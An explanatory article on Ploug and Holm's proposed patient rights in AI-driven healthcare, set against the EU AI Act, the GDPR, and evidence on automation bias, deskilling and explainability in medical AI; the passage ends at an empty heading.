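# Thomas Ploug on patient rights in AI-driven healthcare and the limits of risk-based regulation

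## What did Ploug and his co-authors propose, and what does EU law already give patients?

Thomas Ploug is professor of data and AI ethics at Aalborg University in Denmark. He and Søren Holm, a physician and bioethicist at the universities of Manchester and Oslo, have argued since 2020 that patients should have legal rights when artificial intelligence (AI) helps to diagnose them or plan their treatment. The European Union regulates medical AI chiefly through its general AI law, the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act is risk-based, which means that it classifies AI systems by the danger they pose and sets duties for their makers and users according to the class. Ploug and Holm want to keep the Act and add rights-based regulation, which gives affected people claims they can use in their own cases.

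Suppose a woman has a chest scan at a public hospital. An AI system marks a shadow as probably malignant, a radiologist looks at the image and the mark, and a doctor tells her that she needs a biopsy. She might want to know whether software was used and why it marked that shadow. She might also want someone else to look at the scan, or want a diagnosis made without the software. As of December 2026, EU law entitles her to very little of this. The AI Act and the EU's data protection law leave her out for different reasons.

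### The proposals, 2020 to 2025

Ploug and Holm published two papers on the subject in 2020. In one, in *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy*, they defended a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by AI. In the other, in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, they set out what a patient would have to know to contest an AI diagnosis. In 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, they argued in *Bioethics* for a right to a second opinion, as a remedy for what their subtitle called the inadequacy of risk-based regulation.

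In a 2024 lecture, *AI in medicine*, Holm said that patients should at least know that AI was used in their care, how it was used, and which data the system used. Holm also saw a need for three further rights: to contest effectively, to get a second opinion, and to refuse AI involvement and receive "human only" care. Ploug and Holm use "effective contestability" to mean a patient's ability to challenge an AI-supported diagnosis with the information needed to do so.

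In 2025 Ploug and Holm joined with Rikke Frank Jørgensen, Hanne Marie Motzfeldt and Naomi Ploug to write a commentary for the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*. A press release, the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, names four rights. Patients could request an explanation of an AI-generated diagnosis or treatment plan. They could give consent or take it back, and they could seek a second opinion. The fourth right would let people refuse to have AI diagnose or screen them from publicly available data when they have not agreed to it. (Screening public social media posts for signs of depression would be one example.)

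The 2025 list only partly overlaps with the older ones. It contains no separate right to be told that AI was involved, though the consent right seems to presuppose one, since patients cannot consent to something they don't know about. It also has no separate headings for contestation or the general refusal of AI, which come from the 2020 papers and Holm's lecture. The four headings leave open whether a patient who withholds consent can claim a human-only diagnosis. Without that alternative, the patient has to choose between AI and no care.

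According to the Royal Society of Medicine's release, Ploug and his co-authors want these rights because they think the AI Act overlooks the preferences of individual patients, the systemic and long-term effects of AI, and the disempowerment of patients in regulation. The release wrongly gives 2025 as the year the EU passed the Act. The EU adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first provisions began to apply in 2025.

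### How a diagnostic system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The EU bans practices at the highest level, which now number nine and include social scoring. The Act permits high-risk systems only under strict duties. Limited-risk systems mainly carry disclosure duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and the Act adds almost nothing for all other systems. Most of the strict duties fall on the provider, which makes the system. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it, which in the example is the hospital.

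An AI system can become high-risk by two routes, and the route determines what a patient may ask for. The first is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The second is Article 6(1) with Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws, including the regulations on medical devices (2017/745) and on tests of samples such as blood, known as in vitro diagnostics (2017/746). Software takes the second route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside organisation, a "notified body", to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices need that assessment, including diagnostic imaging and decision-support software. Only a narrow group can fall outside this route, such as certain low-risk devices that their makers may certify themselves.

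The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the full list of obligations that high-risk status places on the hospital. The hospital must assign people with the competence and authority to oversee the system, and ensure that the input data are suitable, as far as it controls them. It must also monitor the system in use, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. The woman with the scan will benefit from these obligations, which an authority enforces, in roughly the way an airline passenger benefits from maintenance rules. She may complain to that authority under Article 85 if she suspects a breach, but she won't get an answer about the shadow on her scan by doing so.

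### The Act's two individual entitlements

Two provisions come much closer to what Ploug and his co-authors want. Article 26(11) obliges deployers to tell people when they are subject to a high-risk system that makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer relies on the system's output for a decision that significantly affects the person and that the person thinks harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could still apply when a radiologist is involved.

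The duty in Article 26(11) covers only high-risk systems "referred to in Annex III". The European Commission's *Article 86* page, which follows the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, shows that the right to explanation is also limited to systems listed in Annex III and excludes those in point 2, on critical infrastructure. Diagnostic devices are high-risk through Annex I. Unless a device also has a use listed in Annex III, the hospital has no duty under Article 26(11) to tell the patient about it and no duty under Article 86 to explain it.

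The fifth point of Annex III does cover some medical uses: systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for healthcare services, systems that assess risk and set prices in health insurance, and systems that triage emergency patients. A system can fall under both annexes at once, and the 2026 amendments to the Act contain a rule for that case. Once the rules apply, a patient whom software ranks in an emergency department queue could therefore demand to be told about it and to have the ranking explained. She could demand neither when software reads her scan, although a missed tumour may matter more to her than her place in a queue.

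EU device law already controls the product, and medical law governs the consultation. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires free and informed consent in medicine, and national law spells out what doctors must tell their patients. A device maker might therefore argue, with some justification, that the individual needs less from the AI Act here. But a general duty to inform a patient about a biopsy does not obviously include a duty to mention the software that prompted it. A specific right would close that gap.

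### Data protection law and the word "solely"

A scan is health data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, also applies. Articles 13 and 14 require the hospital to tell patients, without being asked, why it processes their data, on what legal basis and who receives them. Article 13 covers data the hospital collects from the patient, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere. Under Article 15, the patient can ask for this information and a copy of the data. All three articles also require disclosure of automated decision-making, including "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences. This would help the woman with the scan, but the GDPR requires it only for decisions of the kind that Article 22 describes.

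Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least provide human intervention on request, hear the person's view and let them contest the decision. Decisions based on health data also require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

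A patient diagnosed by software alone would therefore already have claims close to several of those that Ploug and Holm propose. The woman in the example does not, because a radiologist read her scan. Her case is not marginal, since Holm confined his lecture to AI that advises on diagnosis or treatment planning, and the word "solely" excludes cases where AI advises a professional who then decides.

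The Court of Justice of the EU loosened the condition in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, computes scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about them, and the agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when granting or refusing a contract.

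The same reasoning might extend to a hospital where radiologists confirm nearly everything the system marks, since the mark then starts to look like the decision and the doctor's reading like a formality. But the comparison has weak points. SCHUFA concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the Court worried that a person might otherwise get an explanation from neither, whereas a hospital both runs the software and employs the radiologist. The patient would also have to show how heavily the radiologist relied on the output, which is hard to see from outside and perhaps hard for the radiologist to judge. The result would be strange too, because a patient would have more legal protection when her doctor used less independent judgement, and no claim under Article 22 when the radiologist was conscientious.

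Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right to explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, reads this as referring to the explanation right that follows from Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 was thus the natural place to protect people whose cases a human decides with a machine's help, but it does not cover most diagnostic devices because Annex III does not list them.

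### The position in December 2026

Very little of the high-risk regime applies yet. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the AI Act. The law firm Cooley attributes the proposal to worries that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal on 7 May 2026. When Parliament approved the text in June, it stressed in a press release, *AI Act* (2026), that the AI Act would keep its "risk-based approach". The resulting regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July.

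It postponed the main dates. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Article 86 is in a different chapter, whose date stayed at 2 August 2026, so on paper the right to explanation already applies. But Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, was postponed, and the more likely reading is that the right covers no systems before December 2027.

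Older systems will be exempt for longer. A maker that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That deadline may well apply to an AI system that reads scans in a public hospital, while one in a private clinic might never have to comply.

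The Omnibus did not change the law on the matters covered by the 2025 proposals. It did not amend Articles 26 and 86, so the legislators did not extend the duty to inform or the right to explanation to diagnostic devices. Member states, including Denmark, organise their own health services and could also create rights such as a second opinion. They would have to be careful, because according to the first recital of the AI Act, the Act prevents member states from restricting the use of AI systems unless it allows them to. A company could argue that a right to refuse AI is such a restriction.

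Medical devices were disputed throughout the negotiations. Parliament wanted to move the two device regulations from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where only a few of the AI Act's articles apply. The final text moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. It also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where device law protects people equally well, so that the Commission can limit the AI Act's overlapping duties.

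A separate bill could still reverse this by taking devices out of most of the AI Act. The European Parliament (2025), in a summary dated 16 December, describes the bill's purpose as simplifying the device regulations and easing the burden on manufacturers. The law firm Gleiss Lutz concluded from the May deal that the removal of devices from the Act would not go ahead. Taylor Wessing instead expects the device bill to become the main forum for the question, which seems the safer view while the bill is pending. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely retains the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that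 a vote in Parliament was due in December. The Council must also agree.

If the change goes through, the AI Act would no longer require the hospital to oversee the scan reader, monitor it and keep its logs, and any replacement for these duties would have to come from device law. The patient's own rights would barely change, since Articles 26(11) and 86 already do not cover her scan.

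## Why do they think regulation by risk is not enough?

Ploug and Holm do not dispute that medical AI should harm fewer patients if its makers and the hospitals that use it meet their duties under the AI Act. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they call risk-based regulation "necessary" because it relieves people of some of the burden of protecting themselves and can serve wider social interests. But they object that it protects the individual only indirectly, and they give four arguments for supplementing it with rights.

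### Safe systems still harm some patients

Ploug and Holm first argue that some patients will get wrong diagnoses even from AI systems that comply with every rule. They expect diagnostic AI always to make mistakes in practice, because training data contain errors and doctors rarely have complete information about a patient. They also don't think regulators should wait for perfection, since they believe a system passes an important ethical threshold once it performs at least as well as the average doctor. A regulator can reduce the number of wrong diagnoses, but it cannot deal with the risk to a particular patient in a particular clinic. The patient can address that risk herself if the law gives her the means, such as a second opinion.

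MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,934 participants, illustrates this. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. A regulator would have good reason to allow such a system. Yet 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group (against 1.76 in the other group) still had a cancer that surfaced between screening rounds, and they might have wanted more than good average results.

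However, a patient often cannot tell when to use her right, and her doctor may not know either. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before it had been independently evaluated. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a model's performance across a population. A second opinion might have helped a few patients who had some reason to ask for one. But researchers needed population data to discover how poorly the model performed, and risk regulation is good at collecting such data.

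### Effects that appear only in use

The second argument concerns AI's effects on doctors. Automation bias is the tendency of professionals to rely too much on a system's advice, and deskilling is the loss of skill through reliance on a system. Ploug and Holm fear that each makes the other worse. They argue that nobody can predict the full extent of these effects before a hospital installs a system, and that prediction is even harder when a hospital has many systems. A risk assessment made beforehand will therefore miss them, whereas patients can exercise their rights whatever the effects turn out to be.

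This is a little unfair to the AI Act. Ploug and Holm mention that the 2021 draft required developers to evaluate risks continuously and to design systems for human oversight. Under the final Act, makers must also monitor high-risk products after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Article 14 names automation bias and requires makers to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of it. How far these requirements answer the argument depends on whether awareness and monitoring work.

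Awareness seems to offer weak protection. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible but not how large the effect is in a real clinic.

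A missing alert can also mislead. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts.

Training may not solve the problem. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received advice from a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, with serious errors in half the cases. According to Sánchez, this group reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped a little.

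When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert, the physicians' accuracy suffered about equally. This suggests that doctors defer to advice in general, which is a problem for a right that applies only to AI, because Ploug and Holm use automation bias to explain why patients treated with AI in particular need extra protection. A possible answer is that AI advice may affect more patients, since a hospital may run its software on every scan, while a radiologist asks a senior colleague about only a few.

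### Deskilling: the colonoscopy studies

In 2023 there was little direct evidence that AI causes deskilling. Ploug and Holm relied partly on a study in which primary care doctors felt that electronic medical records had reduced their clinical knowledge and confidence. Better evidence came two years later from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctors look.

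Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, whether the software was on depended on the examination date. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

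This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for both, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after exposure to AI. Detection fell in every centre, though The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported that the size of the fall varied greatly. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

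A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
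|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

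Both results may be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when their unaided skill was measured, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. That would help patients little, because a hospital that buys such software will probably keep it. A patient who asked for an examination without AI at a hospital that normally uses it would also be examined under the same conditions as in the Polish study.

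Two other studies are more encouraging, but both have limitations. Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over three years, which an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called "a reassuring signal". But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve with practice over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better unaided, but the study included only six endoscopists. Deskilling is therefore a serious possibility, but researchers have not yet established that it happens.

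If the loss of skill is real, the monitoring that the AI Act requires could easily miss it. The Polish drop occurred in examinations with the software switched off, and the software's maker would normally have no data on those. A hospital could detect the drop by tracking how well its doctors do unaided, and legislators could require hospitals to do so. That requirement would itself be risk regulation, so the argument shows a gap in the present rules but leaves open whether better rules could fill it. A patient's right would not reveal the problem either, because she cannot know that her doctor's detection rate has fallen. She could only protect herself by having someone else check the result.

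Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, criticises this kind of oversight for another reason. The World Health Organization's 2023 guidance on AI for health covers a system from development to monitoring after sale, but Solaiman finds that it offers no accountability or redress designed for patients. Solaiman proposes building the protections of medical law, such as informed consent, into each phase of oversight.

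### Changing the rules

The third argument is that risk rules are hard to correct without unforeseen results. If the criteria for classifying systems made diagnostic AI too expensive, legislators might accept lower accuracy or more bias, and it would be hard to say in advance which patients would suffer. Ploug and Holm think the effects of changing a right are more predictable because the changes start with the patient. For example, if second opinions from doctors proved too costly, legislators could let another AI system provide them, and the consequences for patients would be clear.

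This seems the weakest of the four arguments. The statute sets out what a patient may now claim, but what happens to her also depends on how many people claim it, how long they wait and how good the substitute is. Ploug and Holm concede that evidence on use and cost will emerge only gradually. They also cite their own earlier work on informed consent, which suggests that people come to consent out of habit, partly because consent gives them access to something they want. So rights have dynamic effects too. The argument does hold in a narrower form, since patients would notice if parliament abolished their right to a second opinion, but very few would notice a slightly lower accuracy requirement.

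### Who decides which risks are acceptable?

Finally, Ploug and Holm call risk regulation paternalistic, because a central system decides which risks are acceptable and the people who bear them have no say. They accept that some paternalism is inevitable, but object that patients could decide much more for themselves. People can reasonably disagree about how many false alarms are worth one more detected cancer, or how much accuracy to give up for less bias.

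In a small example from the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues explain that the trial they drew on did not need participants' consent, partly because the AI was a routinely approved device. The product's approval therefore helped determine whether patients had to be asked, even though some of them might have wanted to be.

Still, choice cannot replace minimum standards. A patient cannot test the software herself, and she would gain little from being free to choose a bad system. The proposed rights would let her accept the system's use, refuse it or have its result checked, but they would not let her set the balance between false alarms and missed cancers.

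The three gaps that Ploug and his co-authors named in 2025 largely repeat these arguments. Their point about patient preferences corresponds to the charge of paternalism, and their point about systemic and long-term effects corresponds to automation bias and deskilling. The third gap, disempowerment, resembles the complaint that patients lack the means to protect themselves, but the phrase in the Royal Society of Medicine's release is disempowerment "in regulatory processes", which suggests that patients also have too little part in making the rules. At least in the release, none of the gaps corresponds to the argument that changes to the rules are unpredictable.

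*Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, a legal analysis of the AI Act, supports that criticism. It concludes that the Act creates obligations more than new rights, almost entirely sidelines the people AI is used on, and should have given ordinary people a more substantive role in consultations. But none of the four rights proposed in 2025 would give them such a role. A patient who can demand an explanation still has no influence on how accurate regulators require the AI to be. Patients would have that influence only if patient organisations had a place in the bodies that write the rules and standards.

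### Patients who cannot use their rights

Even a well-drafted right may fail in practice. In *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, Yu (2026) supports rights to know about AI, to choose and contest it, and to have meaningful human involvement, but warns that they can remain formalities. A hospital can disclose its use of AI in terms the patient doesn't understand, and a right to refuse does little for a patient who has no alternative. In an emergency there may be no time to choose. Unconscious patients, people with dementia and young children may depend on others to decide for them. Yu adds that people with poor digital skills, who may benefit most, are the least able to use these rights.

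The best reply to these objections is that they are reasons to attach duties to the rights. Ploug and Holm mean a positive right, which obliges someone to provide something, and they place the duty mainly on the health system. A hospital with a duty to arrange second opinions would have to do more than print the right on a form. Duties would do less to prevent unequal use, because confident and educated patients will probably still use their rights more often. Yu would make safeguards stronger where AI has more authority, the possible harm is greater or the patient is less able to decide. Somebody would then have to classify situations by risk, so the rights would depend on a form of risk regulation.

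Tavory and Pelled, legal scholars at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, raise the deeper objection that choices are not enough for patients who depend on others for their care. Their forthcoming article, *The Duty to Care*, is summarised in the university's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop*. They argue that current regulation treats the patient as an autonomous holder of rights, although patients are often frightened, confused or dependent on professional judgement. They warn that consent supported by AI could become a more polished way of transferring responsibility to the patient. They say existing safeguards such as notice, privacy and transparency are necessary, but want the law also to address whether a system improves patients' ability to receive care and preserves human support for them.

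Tavory and Pelled are mainly concerned with AI that deals with patients directly, for instance by reassuring them or explaining discharge instructions. They accept that accuracy, bias, explainability and accountability may be the central questions for AI that detects tumours, which brings them close to Ploug and Holm. Ploug and Holm also recognise that patients are dependent. They describe explaining a diagnosis as a moral act, in which the doctor must judge what this patient can understand and where she is vulnerable. And a duty of care without a corresponding right leaves the patient waiting for an authority to enforce it. But the objection still has some force, because a patient has to invoke most rights, and someone who has just heard that she may have cancer might not think to do so, whereas a hospital can owe her a duty whether or not she asks.

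### Van Kolfschooten's charter

Hannah van Kolfschooten, a health lawyer who worked at the University of Amsterdam until December 2025, has designed a broader scheme. Van Kolfschooten (2024) criticises the AI Act on similar grounds in *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients’ Rights*, a preprint of an article that appeared in *Digital Society* in April 2025. The criticisms are that the Act neglects the particular problems of healthcare because it covers all sectors, that it concentrates on the safety and quality of products, and that it contains many exceptions for medical devices.

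Her charter would collect 14 rights that all EU member states already recognise in some form, grouped under access to care, privacy, information, autonomy and effective remedy. It would add five new ones:

- a right not to be subject to automated medical decision-making
- a right to meaningful human contact
- a right to mental privacy, which covers data about the brain
- a right to digital health literacy
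- a right to access new healthcare technologies

The first of these draws on Ploug and Holm's 2020 work. It would extend to decisions a professional makes with AI's help and include access to a less automated alternative. The right to new technologies resembles another of Ploug and Holm's proposals in the 2023 paper, that patients should be able to choose an AI diagnosis no doctor can explain if it is likely to be better. Van Kolfschooten's version is weaker because it would give patients a share in generally available technologies but no claim to a specific tool. Her charter has no separate right to a second opinion.

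The larger difference is that van Kolfschooten treats some rights as collective. The right to digital health literacy would belong to patients as a community, and she says that literacy must not become the individual patient's responsibility. This partly addresses the worry about unequal use, because governments would have to help people learn the skills they need to use the other rights. But a collective right like this would cost more and be harder to enforce in court than one patient's claim to an explanation.

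Van Kolfschooten thinks a binding EU regulation would be best in the long run, but she is realistic about the politics and for now would settle for a non-binding recommendation by the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Courts could use such a recommendation to interpret existing rights. She acknowledges that critics of similar proposals for "neurorights", which would protect the brain and mind against new technology, have called instead for precise laws or better enforcement of existing rights. She considers formal recognition "only part of the solution" and wants the EU to adopt specific rules for the marketing, development and use of AI in healthcare alongside the charter.

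## What should patients be told, and what must they be able to contest?

A patient can hardly use any of these rights without information, but it is unclear how much she needs. A clinic could tell her only that a machine made the diagnosis from health data. At the other extreme, it could try to show why the diagnosis was scientifically the best explanation of all her symptoms.

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, decide how much patients should be told by asking what they would use the information for. They propose understanding explainability as effective contestability, which means that a patient should get the explanation she needs to challenge the diagnosis. They took the idea from the GDPR, which lets people contest some automated decisions, and they consider a right merely to say "I disagree" empty.

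### Thirteen items of information

Ploug and Holm think a patient might want to contest four aspects of an AI diagnosis. The first is the use of her personal data, which may be sensitive, out of date or wrong, so her privacy and health are both at stake. The second is bias, because she has an interest in not being discriminated against. The third is the system's performance, because poor performance can harm her. The fourth is how the clinic divides work between software and staff, which can harm her through automation bias and deskilling.

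Suppose a man with dark skin shows a dermatologist a mole. The clinic's AI system rates it as probably melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and the dermatologist wants to remove it. The man contests the diagnosis. The table lists what Ploug and Holm would require the clinic to tell him. The answers in it are invented.

| Aspect | What the clinic must tell him | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1. Types of personal data | A magnified photograph, his age, the mole's position |
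| | 2. Sources of the data | Today's examination and his patient record |
| Bias | 3. Training data | 40,000 photographs, mostly of light skin |
| | 4. Who labelled them | Dermatologists, with biopsy results for about half |
| | 5. Tests for bias | By age and sex, but not by skin colour |
| Performance | 6. How well the system performs | It flags 92% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles |
| | 7. How the maker tested it | On 2,000 photographs from two other hospitals |
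| | 8. Key inputs behind the result | An irregular border and uneven colour |
| | 9. Alternatives and their probability | An unusual but harmless mole, 30% |
| | 10. What would reopen the diagnosis | A biopsy without cancer cells |
| Division of labour | 11. What the AI did | It assessed the photograph first |
| | 12. What the professionals did | The dermatologist examined him and made the diagnosis |
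| | 13. Who is responsible | The dermatologist and the clinic |

With these answers, the man may notice that his record has his age wrong, and he can object that nobody tested the system on different skin colours. Once a patient has plausibly argued that the system is biased in general, Ploug and Holm would entitle him to an investigation of his own case. The clinic could alter the input data to see whether the result changes, or compare the result with that of another system or a doctor.

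The performance figures in the list need further explanation. If 50 of every 1,000 moles at this clinic are melanomas, the system will flag 46 of them along with 190 harmless moles, so only about one in five flagged moles will be a melanoma. Performance also varies greatly between tools and settings. A 2026 meta-analysis, *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, describes a Swedish study in which primary care doctors using a smartphone app caught every invasive melanoma, and an Indian study in which a consumer app had a sensitivity of only 10% for malignant tumours.

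Even with accurate figures, the man could not tell whether his own diagnosis is wrong. Ploug and Holm recognise this, so they also require that patients be told the key inputs, the alternatives and the conditions for reconsidering the diagnosis.

### What every patient should hear

Ploug and Holm think most patients will be satisfied with the doctor's own explanation, so they don't expect doctors to recite thirteen items to everyone. In their view, the clinic must tell every patient that the doctor used advice from an AI system, which EU law does not yet require for most diagnostic devices. It has to give the rest of the information only to patients who contest. Makers and hospitals must still have all of it ready, and hospitals must train staff to explain it and to help patients judge whether they have grounds for a challenge.

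This division keeps consultations short, but a patient who hears only "we used AI" may not realise that she can ask for more. The clinic should probably mention the right to contest as well.

Ploug and Holm would also let patients contest diagnoses made by humans, since doctors can be biased too and cannot fully reconstruct their own reasoning. Patients would need different information to do so, because it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data, but Ploug and Holm did not list what doctors should provide. In a later book chapter, *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (2021), they kept the four aspects but defined fourteen requirements. They also set four conditions for the right itself: it must rest on moral values, protect patients effectively, be proportionate to the costs it imposes on others, and follow from a more general right to contest medical decisions. The condition about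 costs would allow a health service to limit very expensive investigations.

### Why explainability software is not enough

Many computer scientists work on "explainable AI", methods that show how a system gets from input to output. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that these methods often fail to answer what patients ask. They start from the philosopher John Passmore's 1962 argument that a good explanation depends on what the person asking already knows and wants to know. Someone who asks why Jones died learns nothing from the reply that all men are mortal. "Probably because you smoked heavily for decades" can be a good explanation of a patient's lung cancer, even though a biologist could give a deeper one about mutations.

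In principle, an engineer could explain a neural network completely by listing every calculation from the input to the diagnosis. Nobody could make sense of the list, so researchers have developed simpler accounts, of which Ploug and Holm discuss three:

- LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes many small changes to an input and records how the output responds. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, which indicates which features mattered most.
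- Relevance propagation starts from a network's output and works back through its layers, scoring how much each input contributed compared with a neutral state.
- Heat maps colour the parts of an image that most influenced the result. They don't show what it was about those parts that mattered. On the man's photograph, a bright patch at the edge of the mole could mean the shape of the border, its colour or a hair lying across it.

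A doctor then has to put the result into everyday language, which simplifies it again. The methods also have trouble with comparisons. A doctor usually reaches a diagnosis by weighing it against others and can say why she rejected them, whereas most AI systems classify the data without explicitly comparing the possible outcomes.

Ploug and Holm distinguish three kinds of puzzlement that may lie behind a patient's question. If the man wants to be certain before he agrees to surgery, he needs to know how accurate the advice is and why the dermatologist relied on it. If the diagnosis surprises him because his brother's similar mole turned out to be harmless, he needs to know why his own is different. If he suspects that something has gone wrong, he may want to contest the result rather than have it explained. For that he may need facts about how the company developed and tested the system, or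 in some cases a second opinion.

Ploug and Holm now count "who developed this AI, and are there conflicts of interest?" among the questions patients may reasonably ask, but none of the thirteen items on the 2020 list covers these grounds for suspicion.

### Does contestability cost accuracy?

The most accurate AI models are often the hardest to explain, so strictly requiring explanations could force hospitals to use less accurate ones. Ploug and Holm say that contestability avoids this problem, unlike "simulatability", which would require that a person be able to work through every calculation in a reasonable time and would rule out many of the best systems. Contestability mostly requires facts about how the system was developed. Collecting them costs money but doesn't affect the system's accuracy.

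The exception is the requirement to name the key inputs behind a decision. In their 2025 paper, Ploug and Holm say that most widely used methods explain how a system works in general, not why it gave a particular patient his or her result. If so, the clinic could tell the man that irregular borders usually matter, but not whether his affected the result. It would then have to deny him the information or choose a more transparent system, which might be less accurate.

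But they seem to overstate the problem. They themselves describe LIME as making changes around a specific output, which is what the "local" in its name refers to. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, also describe it as approximating a complex model locally, and say that SHAP, another common method, can explain both single results and the model as a whole. Heat maps also show what mattered in a particular image. The clinic can therefore often say something about the man's own case, though it cannot guarantee that the simplified account is true to the model.

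These methods analyse a finished model, so using them does not make the model less accurate. The 2020 claim therefore holds if patients are entitled only to the best available approximation, but it probably fails for the most complex models if patients are entitled to an explanation that is certain to be correct. Ploug and Holm do not say which they mean, although in 2025 they write that an honest doctor must admit the explanation is simplified and may be inaccurate.

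Skin cancer diagnosis is one of the more promising areas for explainable AI. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms, and its explanations closely matched theirs. A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists, whose average accuracy was 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations added. Thirty-four did better with the explanations, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. This is a modest gain for doctors, and it does not show that patients could use the explanations to spot a mistake. Hekler and Buettner point out that most diagnostic systems now in use give no explanation, so hospitals would have to demand one from the makers or add it themselves.

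### General-purpose language models

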